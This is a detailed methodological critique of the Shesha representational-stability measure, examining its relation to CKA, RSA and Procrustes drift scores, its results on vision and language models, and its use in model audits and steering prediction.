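| Sum and difference | Topic sum, politeness difference | Politeness sum, topic difference | −0.34 |

The agreement between copies is 0.91 rather than 1 only because the noise puts tied distances in a random order. The average is 0.50 for the original coordinates and −0.23 for the sums and differences.

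The clearest contrast is between the split that separates the two copies, where the halves agree, and the split that puts all the signal in one half and all the noise in the other. But Shesha averages over many random splits, and in a wide layer neither is likely to occur. Suppose 4,096 neurons store 2,048 values twice. In the original coordinates, a random split puts one copy in each half for about half of the values. In sum-and-difference coordinates, each value is in only one half. How far the score falls depends on whether different values arrange the inputs differently. If hundreds of them track topic, the two halves can still agree.

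Raju proves the point with a noise-free version that can be checked by hand, where the topic values are 2 and −2 and the politeness values are 1 and −1. Its score is exactly 1/2. Rotating only the two topic coordinates lowers the score to 1/6. Converting X to its two principal components instead lowers it to −1/2, although they preserve every distance.

A larger example has 200 inputs and 64 coordinates, each of which mixes the same five independent random variables with a little noise. Its score is 0.903, because any 32 coordinates contain enough information about all five variables. Raju then rotated it onto its principal axes, and the score fell to −0.008, although CKA between the two versions was 1.000. After the rotation, nearly all the variance is in five coordinates. Only about 5% of splits put all five in the same half, and in those the other half is mostly noise. In the rest, the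 two halves contain different, unrelated variables.

In both examples, the score fell because the information was no longer duplicated across coordinates, though none of it was lost. "Redundancy" therefore describes the measure more accurately than "stability", and a comment in the Shesha source code describes high values as "redundant encoding". Redundancy helps if someone removes neurons, but it also uses capacity. Raju leaves open when redundancy is desirable and when it is wasteful.

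### From "uncorrelated" to a mixture

In the January 2026 abstract of a preprint, Raju claimed that stability and similarity were "empirically uncorrelated", with a correlation of about 0.01 across 2,463 configurations in seven domains. The current version has nearly the same pooled correlation, −0.01, but Raju now calls it uninformative. The correlation is 0.75 for configurations without PCA and −0.47 for those with it.

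Only 79 of the 2,463 configurations are unaltered representations. The other 2,384 are transformed versions, made by adding noise, dropping coordinates and so on. For each configuration, Raju computed Shesha and the average of its debiased CKA with three references: an unaltered representation, a PCA version and a standardised version.

| Transformation | Configurations | Correlation between Shesha and CKA |
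|---|---|---|
| Random subsets of coordinates | 201 | 0.92 |
| Random projection | 395 | 0.89 |
| Coordinates with the most variance | 287 | 0.62 |
| Added noise | 395 | 0.58 |
| Normalisation | 158 | 0.34 |
| None | 79 | 0.31 |
| PCA coordinates | 948 | −0.47 |

Pooling hid these relationships because the positive and negative ones cancelled out. Suppose three noisy copies of a representation have similarity and stability values of (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), while three PCA versions have (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1). The correlation is 1 among the noisy copies, −1 among the PCA versions, and 0 across all six. PCA accounts for 38% of the configurations in Raju's data. With a much smaller share, the study would have found a positive correlation and might have concluded that the two measures largely agree.

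The PCA result also has a simpler explanation than a loss of stability. Raju made these configurations by keeping the leading principal components and using them as the new coordinates. CKA with the original stays high as long as those components remain, but Shesha tends to fall because each component becomes a separate coordinate, as in the five-variable example. For the 15 image networks, reducing the representation to 64 components lowered the mean Shesha score from 0.62 to −0.11.

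This procedure both discards the smaller components and changes the coordinates. An analyst could separate the two effects by discarding the same components and then converting the result back to the original neuron coordinates. Raju states that the proof doesn't cover that version. Without that comparison, we can't conclude from the −0.47 that compression itself makes a representation less stable.

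The sample is also mostly biology rather than machine learning. Recordings from mouse neurons, gene activity in single cells and encodings of protein sequences make up 2,015 of the configurations, and language, images, audio and video make up the other 448. Within the seven domains, the correlations range from −0.36 for proteins to 0.06 for gene activity. Each domain mixes several kinds of transformation, so these figures have the same problem as the pooled correlation.

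Even a true correlation of zero would not show that similarity measures miss something. CKA compares two matrices and Shesha describes one, so they can easily vary independently. In one of Raju's synthetic examples, a matrix of random numbers and a slightly noisier copy of it have a CKA of 0.978, while Shesha is about zero. CKA is high because the matrices are nearly the same, and Shesha is low because independent random coordinates have no structure in common. Both scores are correct, and Raju agrees in the current version that the differences don't mean one measure recovers geometry the other misses.

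### Deleting the largest component

Raju's best-known demonstration starts with a synthetic representation whose principal components shrink quickly. Deleting the largest component lowers CKA with the original to 0.27, but the remaining representation has a Shesha of 0.95. After ten deletions, CKA is 0.02 and Shesha is 0.72. Shesha falls to 0.09 only after fifty deletions.

CKA falls because it weights components by variance. The largest component holds about 61% of the variance but 92% of the squared variance. When two representations differ only because one lacks some of the other's components, CKA is the square root of the share of squared variance they still have in common. Without the largest component, that share is 0.076, which gives a CKA of √0.076, or 0.28, very close to the measured value.

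Deleting the largest component removed most of the variance, so a CKA of 0.27 is a reasonable description of how similar the result is to the original. Shesha fell only from 0.98 to 0.95 because the remaining components were still spread over all the coordinates, so the two halves still agreed with each other. That high score doesn't show that the original structure survived, and an auditor who relied on Shesha alone would see almost no sign that the largest component was gone.

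The January abstract presented this experiment as evidence that stability is sensitive to fine structure that similarity overlooks. Raju has since run a more direct test, adding noise only to the 478 smallest of 512 components. The rank correlation between the complete original and noisy RDMs fell below 0.95 first, and CKA did so at twice that noise level. Shesha detected the change no earlier than CKA. In this test, the RDM correlation was therefore the most sensitive of the three to noise in small components, which is relevant to audits where those components matter.

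### Changing the training method

Raju also trained ResNet-18 image networks with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which searches for weights at which the network's error stays low even if the weights shift slightly. SAM's radius sets the size of that shift, and a radius of zero gives ordinary training. Raju tested six radii, with 15 random seeds for each.

| SAM radius | Shesha, CIFAR-10 | CKA with ordinary training, CIFAR-10 | Shesha, CIFAR-100 | CKA with ordinary training, CIFAR-100 |
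|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.806 | 1.000 | 0.805 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.831 | 0.949 | 0.805 | 0.772 |
| 0.05 | 0.872 | 0.938 | 0.806 | 0.777 |
| 0.1 | 0.872 | 0.933 | 0.814 | 0.775 |
| 0.2 | 0.851 | 0.925 | 0.822 | 0.765 |

On each dataset, Shesha's peak value was higher than its value with ordinary training for all 15 seeds. Accuracy also rose, by up to about one percentage point. This is good evidence that changing the training can make a representation more redundant across its coordinates, at least in this architecture, though the gain on CIFAR-100 is small.

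The CKA columns are harder to interpret because they lack a control, the CKA between two ordinary runs with different seeds. The 1.000 at radius zero is the baseline compared with itself. On CIFAR-100, almost the entire drop occurs at the smallest radius, and a radius twenty times larger makes little further difference, as we would expect if most of the drop came from retraining the network rather than from SAM. Li and Ni's CIFAR-100 networks, which differed only in their seed, had a CKA of 0.852. Their training and version of CKA were different, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but retraining alone clearly lowers the score.

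### DINOv2 and the vision benchmark

The largest experiment on existing models tests 170 pretrained vision models from 36 families on six sets of ordinary images. It compares Shesha with LogME, an estimate of how well a model's features suit a labelled task. LogME treats the labels as a weighted sum of the features plus noise and calculates how probable the actual labels are, averaging over possible weights. A higher value means the features suit the task better, and researchers use it to predict how well a model will transfer to new data.

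Raju's main example is DINOv2, a model that learned from unlabelled images. These are the results for its largest version:

| Images | LogME rank out of 170 | Shesha rank out of 170 | Shesha score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 160 | 0.414 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3 | 158 | 0.319 |
| Flowers-102 | 3 | 168 | 0.152 |
| DTD (textures) | 30 | 129 | 0.502 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 16 | 4 | 0.987 |
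| Oxford Pets | 30 | 141 | 0.569 |

DINOv2 is among the best models for transfer on several datasets, but its Shesha scores are in the bottom quarter on five of the six datasets. Chance in the random splits doesn't explain the low scores, since one large DINOv2 variant came last of 170 models on CIFAR-10 with each of three sets of splits.

The satellite images are an important exception. DINOv2 scores 0.987 on them but 0.152 on flowers, so a Shesha score describes a model on a particular set of inputs. An auditor who calls DINOv2 unstable needs to say which images were used.

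DINOv2 has the highest participation ratio in the benchmark, meaning its variance is spread over more directions than any other model's. Its low scores therefore don't mean that it uses few directions, either. Raju attributes them to how those directions map onto neurons, with different neurons carrying different information, so that random halves of the neurons arrange the images differently. A representation with little redundancy may be making full use of its neurons, which would be consistent with good transfer.

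Results from the larger set of 36 families don't support the general conflict between transfer and stability that an earlier version of the preprint called a "geometric tax". The correlation between LogME and Shesha is 0.21 and not statistically significant, and models such as CLIP, which learned by matching images to captions, often do well on both. Raju now calls DINOv2 an isolated case.

Its successor, DINOv3, scores much higher on Shesha and still transfers well. The developers made several changes, including adding Gram anchoring, which keeps the inner products between parts of an image close to those in an earlier copy of the model. Raju rightly declines to credit Gram anchoring with the improvement. Inner products don't change under rotation, so the technique doesn't directly favor any set of coordinates, though it could still affect them indirectly during training.

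The earlier version also reported that hierarchical networks, which process images at several scales, were significantly more stable than single-scale ones on five of six datasets. In the current version, that advantage is significant only on Flowers-102. On Oxford Pets, hierarchical networks average 0.67 and single-scale networks 0.74, a gap of more than three standard errors. Yet the reported p-value is 1.000, which is typical of a one-sided test when the difference is opposite to the direction tested. The methods section describes the tests as two-sided. If they were in fact one-sided, the table does not show a probable disadvantage for hierarchical networks.

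Models that learned by matching images to text have a more consistent advantage. On all six datasets, their average score is 0.06 to 0.17 higher than that of self-supervised models. The two groups also differ in architecture and training data, so the comparison doesn't establish that the training objective causes the difference.

### Does the score predict anything useful?

If two halves of a representation arrange inputs differently, probes trained on different halves might also differ in accuracy. Raju tested this on the same 170 models. For each model and dataset, Raju trained 100 linear probes to predict the labels, each from a random half of the coordinates. The training and test images stayed fixed, so any variation in accuracy came from the choice of coordinates. A negative correlation between Shesha score and this variation means that models with higher scores had more consistent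 probes.

LogME could confound the result, because features that suit the task well tend to produce consistent probes. Raju therefore also calculated partial correlations, which remove the part of each quantity that LogME can predict and correlate what is left.

| Images | Shesha and probe variability | The same, controlling for LogME | LogME and probe variability, controlling for Shesha |
|---|---|---|---|
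| CIFAR-10 | −0.294 | −0.318 | −0.939 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.337 | −0.513 | −0.860 |
| DTD | −0.405 | −0.371 | −0.507 |
| EuroSAT | −0.690 | −0.454 | −0.723 |
| Flowers-102 | 0.379 | 0.087 | −0.833 |
| Oxford Pets | −0.117 | −0.352 | −0.713 |

Before the control, higher Shesha scores were significantly associated with more consistent probes on four datasets, as expected. The association was too weak to be significant on Oxford Pets and was reversed on Flowers-102. After the control, higher scores went with more consistent probes on every dataset except Flowers-102, where no significant association remained. Controlling instead for the probes' average accuracy left significant associations on only four datasets.

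This test should favour Shesha because both use random halves of the coordinates, but LogME was the better predictor on all six datasets. On the five datasets where Shesha helped, it accounted for roughly 10% to 26% of the variation in ranks that LogME left unexplained, based on the squared partial correlations.

Shesha has the advantage of not needing labels. An auditor who has labels for fraud can train probes on random halves and measure their variability directly, which answers the question better than Shesha or LogME. When no labels are available, Shesha gives a weak indication of which models deserve caution.

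Shesha doesn't reliably indicate robustness to damaged inputs. Raju's benchmark also includes 38 datasets with corrupted images, on which Raju found no consistent relationship between Shesha and how well models cope with the corruption. The definition gives no reason to expect one. Shesha tests what happens when half the coordinates are missing, whereas blurring a photograph changes the coordinates' values without removing any.

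### Are the coordinates arbitrary?

The main objection to Shesha is that it depends on a choice of axes that may mean nothing. As with retrained networks, rotating the representation doesn't change the outputs if the weights that follow undo the rotation. Rotating Raju's 64-coordinate example back to its original axes would raise its score from about zero to 0.90. A developer who wanted to pass an audit could therefore raise a low score without changing the model's behaviour.

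Raju accepts the concern but replies that some procedures use individual coordinates. Pruning deletes neurons to make a network smaller, dropout switches off random neurons during training, and analysts sometimes train probes on a subset of neurons. A rotation that leaves XXᵀ unchanged can make a practical difference to all of these. If a layer stores its code twice, an engineer can safely delete one copy. After a rotation into sum-and-difference coordinates, deleting half of the neurons might remove only noise, or it might remove the entire signal.

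The reply is sound for these uses, but Shesha isn't an exact match even for pruning, because it compares two halves of the features with each other, while someone who prunes a network wants to know how the surviving neurons compare with the full set. Model P has a Shesha score of −0.5, yet deleting its politeness neuron leaves a topic-only RDM that still has a correlation of 0.87 with the complete one. Deleting the topic neuron instead lowers the correlation to 0. An auditor who knows which neurons a developer plans to remove should compare the RDMs before and after removing them.

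One earlier version of the argument included a warning that interventions such as activation patching (copying activations from one run of a model into another) and steering (adding a chosen vector to the activations) would be less reliable when Shesha is low. But many of these methods use directions that combine all the coordinates, and such a direction can work equally well after a rotation if the analyst rotates it too. The current version limits its claim about interpretability to linear probes on subsets of coordinates and describes the links to patching and steering as untested in the study.

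An auditor can check how much a score depends on the coordinates by applying random rotations to X and recomputing Shesha each time. For a given number of coordinates, the average over random rotations depends only on XXᵀ, so it reflects the overall arrangement of the inputs. If the layer's own score is close to that average, its neurons have no special role in the score. If the layer's score is much lower, individual neurons probably carry different information, and removing some of them is riskier. The check uses only X and takes little computing time.

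### Replication

Almost all the evidence for Shesha comes from its inventor, and no independent replication appears to have been published. *Geometric Phase Transition Enables Extreme Hippocampal Memory Capacity* (Raju, 2026) applies the measure to recordings from birds' brains. Chickadees, which hide food and remember where they put it, had an average score of 0.245 in the hippocampus, an area important for spatial memory. Zebra finches, which don't hide food, scored 0.166.

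Here the coordinates are individual neurons, so the objection that the axes are arbitrary is weaker. But the recordings are small, and the finch recordings had a median of six neurons, which can be split into halves of three in only ten ways. When Raju reduced the chickadee recordings to six neurons as well, the difference between the species remained (p = 0.025). The study extends the measure to another kind of data, but it isn't an outside check on the claims about neural networks, because the same person designed both analyses.

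Outside researchers could easily repeat much of the work, since the code is public and the 170 vision models come from a public library. They would need to be careful with the term "sample split", which refers to two different procedures. The one in the software guide draws random subsets of the inputs, while the one in Raju's preprint requires repeated observations of each input. The preprint includes no tests of either version, since all its results for Shesha use the feature split.

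## Does stability detect drift better? The direct comparisons

Feature-split stability only weakly predicts how consistent probes will be. But a companion paper, *The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026), argues that stability detects drift more sensitively than CKA and with fewer false alarms than Procrustes distance. The paper also claims that stability predicts how well a model can be steered by adding a vector to its activations.

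The paper dates from April 2026. Raju's abstract for *The Geometric Canary* at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, has the same headline figures.

### The claims and the experiments

The main experiment compares 23 pairs of language models with 0.14 billion to 7 billion parameters. Nearly every pair consists of a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version that its developer trained further to follow instructions. Raju gave both models in each pair four sets of 50 prompts (facts, descriptions, instructions and conversation), averaged the final layer's vectors over the tokens of each prompt, and scaled each average to length 1.

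In other experiments, Raju damaged models by known amounts. Raju added random noise at 51 levels to 26 sentence embedding models, which produce one vector per sentence, and recorded the drift and a sentiment classifier's accuracy. Raju also tested 16 language models with noise, quantization (storing the weights with fewer bits) and LoRA modifications, which add a low-rank matrix to a model's weights. The LoRA modifications vary in rank and initialization scale. Raju mentions no training data for them, so they appear to be random changes instead of real fine-tunes.

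| Claim about Shesha | Evidence |
|---|---|
| More sensitive than CKA | Average drift of 25.1% across the 23 pairs, compared with 12.9% for CKA |
| Earlier warning than CKA | Drift passed 5% at a lower noise level in 19 of 26 embedding models (73%) and at the same level in the other 7 |
| Fewer false alarms than Procrustes | Alarms for 7.3% of harmless changes, compared with 44% |

### The drift score is RSA between versions

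Raju defines the drift between a base model's representation X and the instruction-tuned model's representation Y as

drift = 1 − ρ(D(X), D(Y)),

where D is the full list of cosine distances between prompts and ρ is Spearman's correlation. Each RDM uses all the coordinates, and nothing in the formula splits them into halves. This is RSA between two versions of a model, subtracted from 1.

The appendix gives the same formula for the noise experiments. The drift function described in the software guide, Shesha's *Drift Metrics*, also returns 1 minus the correlation between two RDMs. The guide's example for monitoring fine-tuning records this number as "drift" and the feature-split score as "stability".

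The drift experiments therefore don't test feature-split stability. The name "unsupervised Shesha" refers to the feature-split score in the steering experiments and to RSA in the drift experiments. The paper's central contrast, that unsupervised stability fails at predicting steering but excels at detecting drift, is between two different measures.

Rotation therefore can't explain the results. Raju attributes Shesha's advantage over CKA to its sensitivity to rotations, which CKA ignores. Feature-split stability is sensitive to rotations, but RSA with full cosine RDMs ignores them, as CKA does, which Raju shows in *Geometric Stability*. That paper also groups the correlation between RDMs with CKA as a measure that compares two representations.

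Raju's other explanation is that instruction tuning changes many small principal components, which CKA weights only lightly. This could be right, but it has nothing to do with rotation, because rotation doesn't change the variance of any component.

RSA and CKA are even more closely related here than usual. When every row has length 1, the cosine distance between two rows is 1 minus their inner product. Debiased CKA, the version Raju used, also depends only on inner products between different inputs. With 50 prompts, both scores therefore start from the same 1,225 numbers for each model. CKA centers these numbers and compares their sizes, while RSA compares their ranks.

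Feature-split stability would behave very differently as a drift detector. It barely fell when Raju deleted the largest component of one representation, but it collapsed when Raju rotated another. An auditor who used it to monitor a model could therefore miss a large loss of structure and flag a change of axes as drift.

### What the percentages measure

The drift scores of 25.1% for RSA and 12.9% for CKA are on different scales. The RSA score is one minus the rank correlation between two lists of distances (0.749), while the CKA score is one minus the cosine between two centered Gram matrices (0.871). Neither score is a percentage of the model's structure, so we can't conclude that RSA detected twice as much change.

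The angular conversion that Cloos and colleagues apply to Procrustes similarity preserves the order of any set of scores, but it changes the size of the drift even when the models and data stay the same. Applied to a CKA of 0.871, it raises the drift from 12.9% to 33%, more than the 25.1% that Raju reports for Shesha. If we also convert Shesha's rank correlation of 0.749, its drift rises to 46%, and the ratio of Shesha's drift to CKA's falls from nearly 2 to 1.4.

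Raju's noise experiment on the 16 language models also suggests that RSA drift and CKA drift differ in scale. As the noise rises from 0.01 to 0.50, RSA drift rises from 0.3% to 71.6% and CKA drift from 0.2% to 43.0%. RSA drift stays between 1.5 and 1.7 times CKA drift throughout, whereas the ratio would be larger at low noise levels than at high ones if RSA could detect slight damage that CKA missed. Quantization gives about the same ratio: drift is 2.1% for RSA and 1.4% for CKA with 8-bit weights, and 6.2% and 4.2% with 4-bit weights.

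Comparing the 23 model pairs can't show which measure is more accurate, because the experiment has no independent record of how much each model changed. For example, doubling every CKA drift value would give 25.8% and make CKA look more sensitive than Shesha.

The same caution applies to the finding that RSA drift was 2.37 times CKA drift for factual prompts but only 1.44 times for instructions. Raju suggests that instruction tuning reorganises a model more broadly for prompts that aren't instructions. But a ratio doesn't show how large either drift was, since drifts of 4% and 2% have the same ratio as drifts of 40% and 20%. To support the conclusion, Raju would need to compare the size of the drift across the four kinds of prompt.

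### How a shared threshold picks the winner

The early-warning result depends on the same difference in scale. Raju uses the same 5% alarm threshold for every drift measure. A measure that gives larger scores will pass 5% sooner even if it contains no extra information.

On average, RSA passed the threshold at a noise level of 0.123 and CKA at 0.136. Raju tested noise in steps of 0.01, so the gap is little more than one step. In the averages for the 26 embedding models, CKA would pass its threshold at the same noise level as RSA if that threshold were lowered to about 3.6%.

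Procrustes distance was the first measure to pass 5%, at a noise level of 0.04. Raju regards this as oversensitivity rather than success because accuracy hadn't fallen yet. The objection is reasonable, since an early alarm isn't necessarily a good one, but it applies equally to the comparison between RSA and CKA.

The averages for the embedding models show why Procrustes reacts so soon. The last column, added to Raju's data, is the squared Procrustes score.

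| Noise | Loss of accuracy | RSA drift | CKA drift | Procrustes drift | Procrustes drift, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0% | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.076 | 0.006 |
| 0.10 | 0.4% | 0.054 | 0.039 | 0.154 | 0.024 |
| 0.15 | 1.4% | 0.115 | 0.090 | 0.232 | 0.054 |
| 0.20 | 2.8% | 0.208 | 0.171 | 0.315 | 0.099 |
| 0.30 | 9.4% | 0.488 | 0.411 | 0.484 | 0.234 |

When the noise doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, Procrustes drift doubles, while RSA drift and CKA drift each grow more than fourfold. In this range, Procrustes drift is roughly proportional to the noise, and the other two are roughly proportional to its square. The square of a small number is much smaller than the number itself, so Procrustes drift passes a low threshold first.

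Squaring the Procrustes score preserves the order of its values but raises the noise level that triggers the alarm from 0.04 to nearly 0.15, so Procrustes goes from the first measure to react to the last. Because such a harmless change reverses the result, this comparison can't show which measure is most sensitive.

This also accounts for much of what Raju describes as a 37-fold inflation for the smallest LoRA change, where Procrustes drift was 1.50% and RSA drift was 0.04%. As a proportion, 0.04% is 0.0004, and its square root is 0.02, or 2%. On that scale, the RSA score is slightly larger than the Procrustes score.

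The test in *Geometric Stability* that added noise only to small components has the same weakness, because it used one threshold for both the RDM correlation and CKA. It shows that RSA scores fall faster than CKA scores under this noise, but not that RSA is better at telling harmful changes from harmless ones.

### Comparisons that don't depend on the scale

A fairer test is whether a measure gives higher scores to harmful changes than to harmless ones. The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful change has a higher drift score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling or squaring them doesn't change it.

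Raju reports AUCs for the LoRA changes, along with rank correlations between drift and loss of accuracy in two other experiments:

| Test | RSA | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, LoRA changes | 0.990 | 0.987 | 0.988 |
| Correlation with loss of accuracy, 26 embedding models | 0.927 | 0.937 | 0.935 |
| Correlation with loss of accuracy, 15 language models | 0.915 | 0.912 | 0.903 |

The measures perform almost equally well. In 1,000 random pairs, each with one harmful and one harmless change, we would expect RSA to order about 990 correctly and CKA about 987. CKA has the highest correlation for embedding models and RSA for language models, but the largest gap in either row is 0.012.

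Raju agrees that all three measures predict loss of accuracy about equally well, but claims that they differ in how early and how reliably they raise an alarm. The best evidence on reliability is a test that gives each measure its own threshold, set so that 5% of harmless changes trigger an alarm. In that test, RSA detected 90.2% of harmful changes and Procrustes detected 85.4%. These percentages match 37 and 35 detections out of 41, so the difference could be as small as two cases. Raju gives no figure for CKA, although the comparison with CKA matters most to the claim.

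The false-alarm rates again use a shared threshold. Raju counts an alarm as false when accuracy has fallen by less than 1%. At that setting, the rate was 7.3% for both RSA and CKA, compared with 44% for Procrustes. The abstract compares Shesha's sensitivity with CKA's and its false alarms with Procrustes's, so a reader could miss that Shesha had no advantage over CKA in false alarms.

These alarms are false only for an auditor concerned with accuracy on the tested task, and are correct for one who wants to know whether the developer has altered the model.

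The high correlations with accuracy show that the measures respond sensibly to increasing damage, but they are weaker evidence that a drift score from an ordinary update would predict how much the update harms the model. In the noise experiments, Raju increases the noise, which raises both drift and errors. Any number that rises steadily with noise, including the noise level itself, would correlate highly with loss of accuracy.

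On these tests, RSA detects damage about as well as CKA and Procrustes distance, so these results give an auditor who already uses RSA no reason to switch. Each of the three measures needs its own threshold, based on the scores it gives to harmless changes.

### Figures that disagree within the paper

Several results differ between the main text and the figure captions or appendix:

| Result | Main text | Caption or appendix |
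|---|---|---|
| False alarms, Procrustes | 44% | 38.7% |
| False alarms, Shesha | 7.3% | 6.5% |
| Shesha drift, 8-bit quantization | 0.74% | 2.1% |
| Shesha drift, 4-bit quantization | 3.6% | 6.2% |

The discrepancy in Shesha's false-alarm rate doesn't change the conclusion, since Procrustes has about six times as many false alarms either way. If both of Shesha's rates refer to the 124 harmless cases in the caption, they differ by a single alarm. The discrepancy for 4-bit quantization matters more, because 3.6% is below the alarm threshold and 6.2% is above it.

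The text also states that drift rises steadily with the rank of a LoRA change, but in the appendix, average Shesha drift falls from 4.7% at rank 4 to 2.9% at rank 8.

The Procrustes scores for the 23 pairs also look odd. Procrustes drift is lower than CKA drift in all 11 pairs with up to 1.1 billion parameters and higher in all 12 larger pairs. Between the 0.5-billion and 1.5-billion Qwen2 models, Procrustes drift jumps from 2.9% to 22.3%, while CKA drift stays at about 5% and RSA drift rises only from 10.9% to 13.0%. This pattern suggests that the Procrustes calculation differed between the smaller and larger models. Until someone reruns the code, those scores are poor evidence about instruction tuning.

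One pair compares Pythia-1B with Pythia-1B-deduped, a model trained separately on the same data with duplicates removed, so it doesn't test instruction tuning. This pair has the second-lowest RSA drift, at 10.6%. Two separately trained models can therefore score as more alike on RSA than a base model and its instruction-tuned version.

### Where RSA and CKA really disagree

A difference of scale can't fully explain the gap between RSA and CKA drift. Under noise, the ratio of RSA drift to CKA drift hardly varied, but across model families it ranged from 1.14 for BLOOM to 5.23 for Llama. In Llama-3.2-1B, instruction tuning produced an RSA drift of 34.9% and a CKA drift of 6.7%. Among the 23 pairs, this is the fifth-largest drift by RSA but only the fifteenth-largest by CKA. An auditor who could investigate only the five models with the most drift would therefore include it if they used RSA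 but not if they used CKA.

Such disagreements are uncommon. Across the 23 pairs, the rank correlation between RSA drift and CKA drift is 0.76, or 0.89 without the two Llama pairs.

Ranking may be part of the cause. By Raju's formula, the drift between models P and L from the earlier examples would be 50%, compared with 1.2% for ordinary CKA, because ranking magnifies their small differences in distance. In Llama, instruction tuning might likewise have rearranged many small differences between prompts and left the largest ones unchanged.

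Another possible cause is the input text. Raju applied a chat template wherever a model had one. A chat template adds markers, and sometimes a fixed header, around each prompt. If the instruction-tuned model had a template and the base model didn't, they received different text, and part of the measured drift would come from the template rather than the training.

A header could affect RSA more than CKA. These language models process text from left to right, so a header at the start produces the same vectors for every prompt. Averaging over all the tokens then adds nearly the same vector to each row, though its weight depends on the prompt's length. CKA largely removes this common shift by centering the columns, but the shift changes the cosine distances used in RSA. The published results don't show whether this happened in Llama.

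An auditor could separate these explanations with little extra work. Giving both models identical text would remove the effect of the template, and centering before computing cosine distances would reduce the effect of any common shift. Replacing Spearman's correlation with Pearson's would then show how much of the drift depends on ranks. Raju lists this Pearson version among the drift metrics but omits it from the results tables.

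If RSA drift stayed high after the first two checks, the auditor would have found a change that CKA gives little weight to. They could then look at which pairs of prompts had changed rank the most. These might be requests that the base model arranged by subject and the new version arranges by whether it should refuse. Such a change could matter a lot in a safety audit even if it moves the vectors very little.

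### Predicting steering from labels

The steering experiments use a different score, which Raju calls supervised Shesha. It is the Spearman correlation between a model's RDM and a label RDM, a comparison already available in Nili and colleagues' 2014 toolbox. The score involves no perturbation. It measures how well a representation supports a task, and Raju elsewhere treats that property as distinct from stability.

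The paper also defines three other supervised scores. The first is the variance ratio, the share of total variance that lies between classes, which is 0.90 for model P with topic labels and 0.10 with politeness labels. The second is the average distance between classes divided by the average distance within them. The third is the only one of the three that measures stability. It is how closely the directions that best separate the classes agree when they are computed on the inputs and again on random subsamples of them, but the tables of steering results don't include it.

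To measure steerability, Raju trained a linear probe to separate the classes, scaled its weight vector to length 1, and added multiples of that vector to each sentence's embedding. Steerability was the largest resulting drop in the probe's accuracy. Raju computed the predictors on one set of sentences and tested steering on another, which prevents overlap from inflating the correlations.

The tests used generated sentences with positive or negative sentiment (69 embedding models), film reviews from SST-2 (35 models), and sentence pairs from MNLI (35 models). The MNLI task is to decide whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives each predictor's rank correlation with steerability. The Fisher discriminant compares the distance between classes with the spread within them, and the silhouette score measures how much closer inputs are to their own class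 than to the nearest other class.

| Predictor | Generated sentences | SST-2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA with labels | 0.894 | 0.962 | 0.974 |
| Fisher discriminant | 0.888 | 0.885 | 0.952 |
| Silhouette score | 0.889 | 0.884 | 0.650 |
| Procrustes | 0.797 | 0.976 | 0.886 |
| Feature-split stability | 0.767 | 0.103 | 0.221 |
| RSA with labels, controlling for Fisher and silhouette | 0.665 | 0.764 | 0.620 |
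| Procrustes, with the same controls | −0.089 | 0.522 | 0.491 |
| Feature-split stability, with the same controls | 0.053 | −0.036 | 0.100 |

RSA with labels is only slightly ahead of the Fisher discriminant on the generated sentences and MNLI, and Procrustes is slightly ahead of RSA on SST-2. The paper doesn't specify which two matrices this Procrustes score compares, so the score would be hard to reuse.

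The partial correlations are the strongest evidence in the steering experiments. After controlling for the Fisher discriminant and the silhouette score, RSA with labels still accounts for roughly 38% to 58% of the remaining variation in ranks. Raju concludes that stability makes control possible. A simpler explanation is that RSA, because it uses cosine distances and ranks, captures some class separation that the other two scores miss.

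Part of the relationship may come from how Raju measures steerability. For two classes, the probe classifies a sentence by the sign of w · e + b, where e is the sentence's embedding. Adding α times the unit vector along w changes this sum by α‖w‖ for every sentence. A large enough shift puts all the sentences in one class, which reduces accuracy to 50% if the classes are balanced. A probe that starts at 95% accuracy then loses 45 points, while one that starts at 75% loses 25. Models with well-separated classes would therefore score as more steerable just because their probes started with higher accuracy. Controlling for starting accuracy would test this directly, but Raju doesn't do so.

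On MNLI, steering along the probe's direction lowered accuracy only 1.3 times as much as moving in a random direction, compared with 10.8 times for the generated sentences. The average correlation with the label RDM was only 0.02. The correlation of 0.974 therefore reflects an accurate ranking of models on an effect only slightly larger than that of random movement.

Feature-split stability does well only on the generated sentences. Raju built them from a template in which sentiment is a main source of variation, so a representation with consistent halves tends to be consistent about sentiment too. Real film reviews also vary in subject, length and style, and the two halves can match on all of those without separating praise from criticism. The correlation on SST-2 is 0.103 and disappears after the controls. For MNLI, the main text reports 0.35 as not significant, while the appendix gives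 0.221. The lower figure is more plausible because the same table lists another predictor's correlation of 0.343, from the same number of models, as significant.

Sentence embedding models don't write text, so none of these results shows that a chatbot with a high score would be steerable. Raju acknowledges that tests on models that generate text are still needed. In *Predictable Steering* (2026), Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues studied one such model, Gemma-2-9B-IT, using d′, an index of how well two contrasting sets of activations separate along the steering direction. They describe d′ as an established predictor of which datasets allow effective steering, and they found that it also identified the best layer to steer on five sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviour.

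Like RSA with labels, d′ measures separation between labelled groups, not stability. Hundia and colleagues tested it on steering in a language model, so it is the better-supported choice for auditing a chatbot. Either score can help an auditor decide which models or layers to try first. The auditor still has to add the steering vector and read the model's output to find out whether steering works.

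## Choosing and calibrating a measure for a given audit

In Raju's tests, RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance were about equally good at separating harmful changes from harmless ones. In many audits, the formula therefore matters less than what the auditor compares, which inputs they use and where they set the threshold, and the right choices for these depend on the question the audit is meant to answer.

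### Has the model changed since sign-off?

If the auditor stored the matrix X for the approved version, Procrustes distance and debiased CKA are a reasonable pair of drift scores, because CKA alone can miss a loss of useful information. The most likely mistake is to conclude from a small drift score that everything built on the representation still works.

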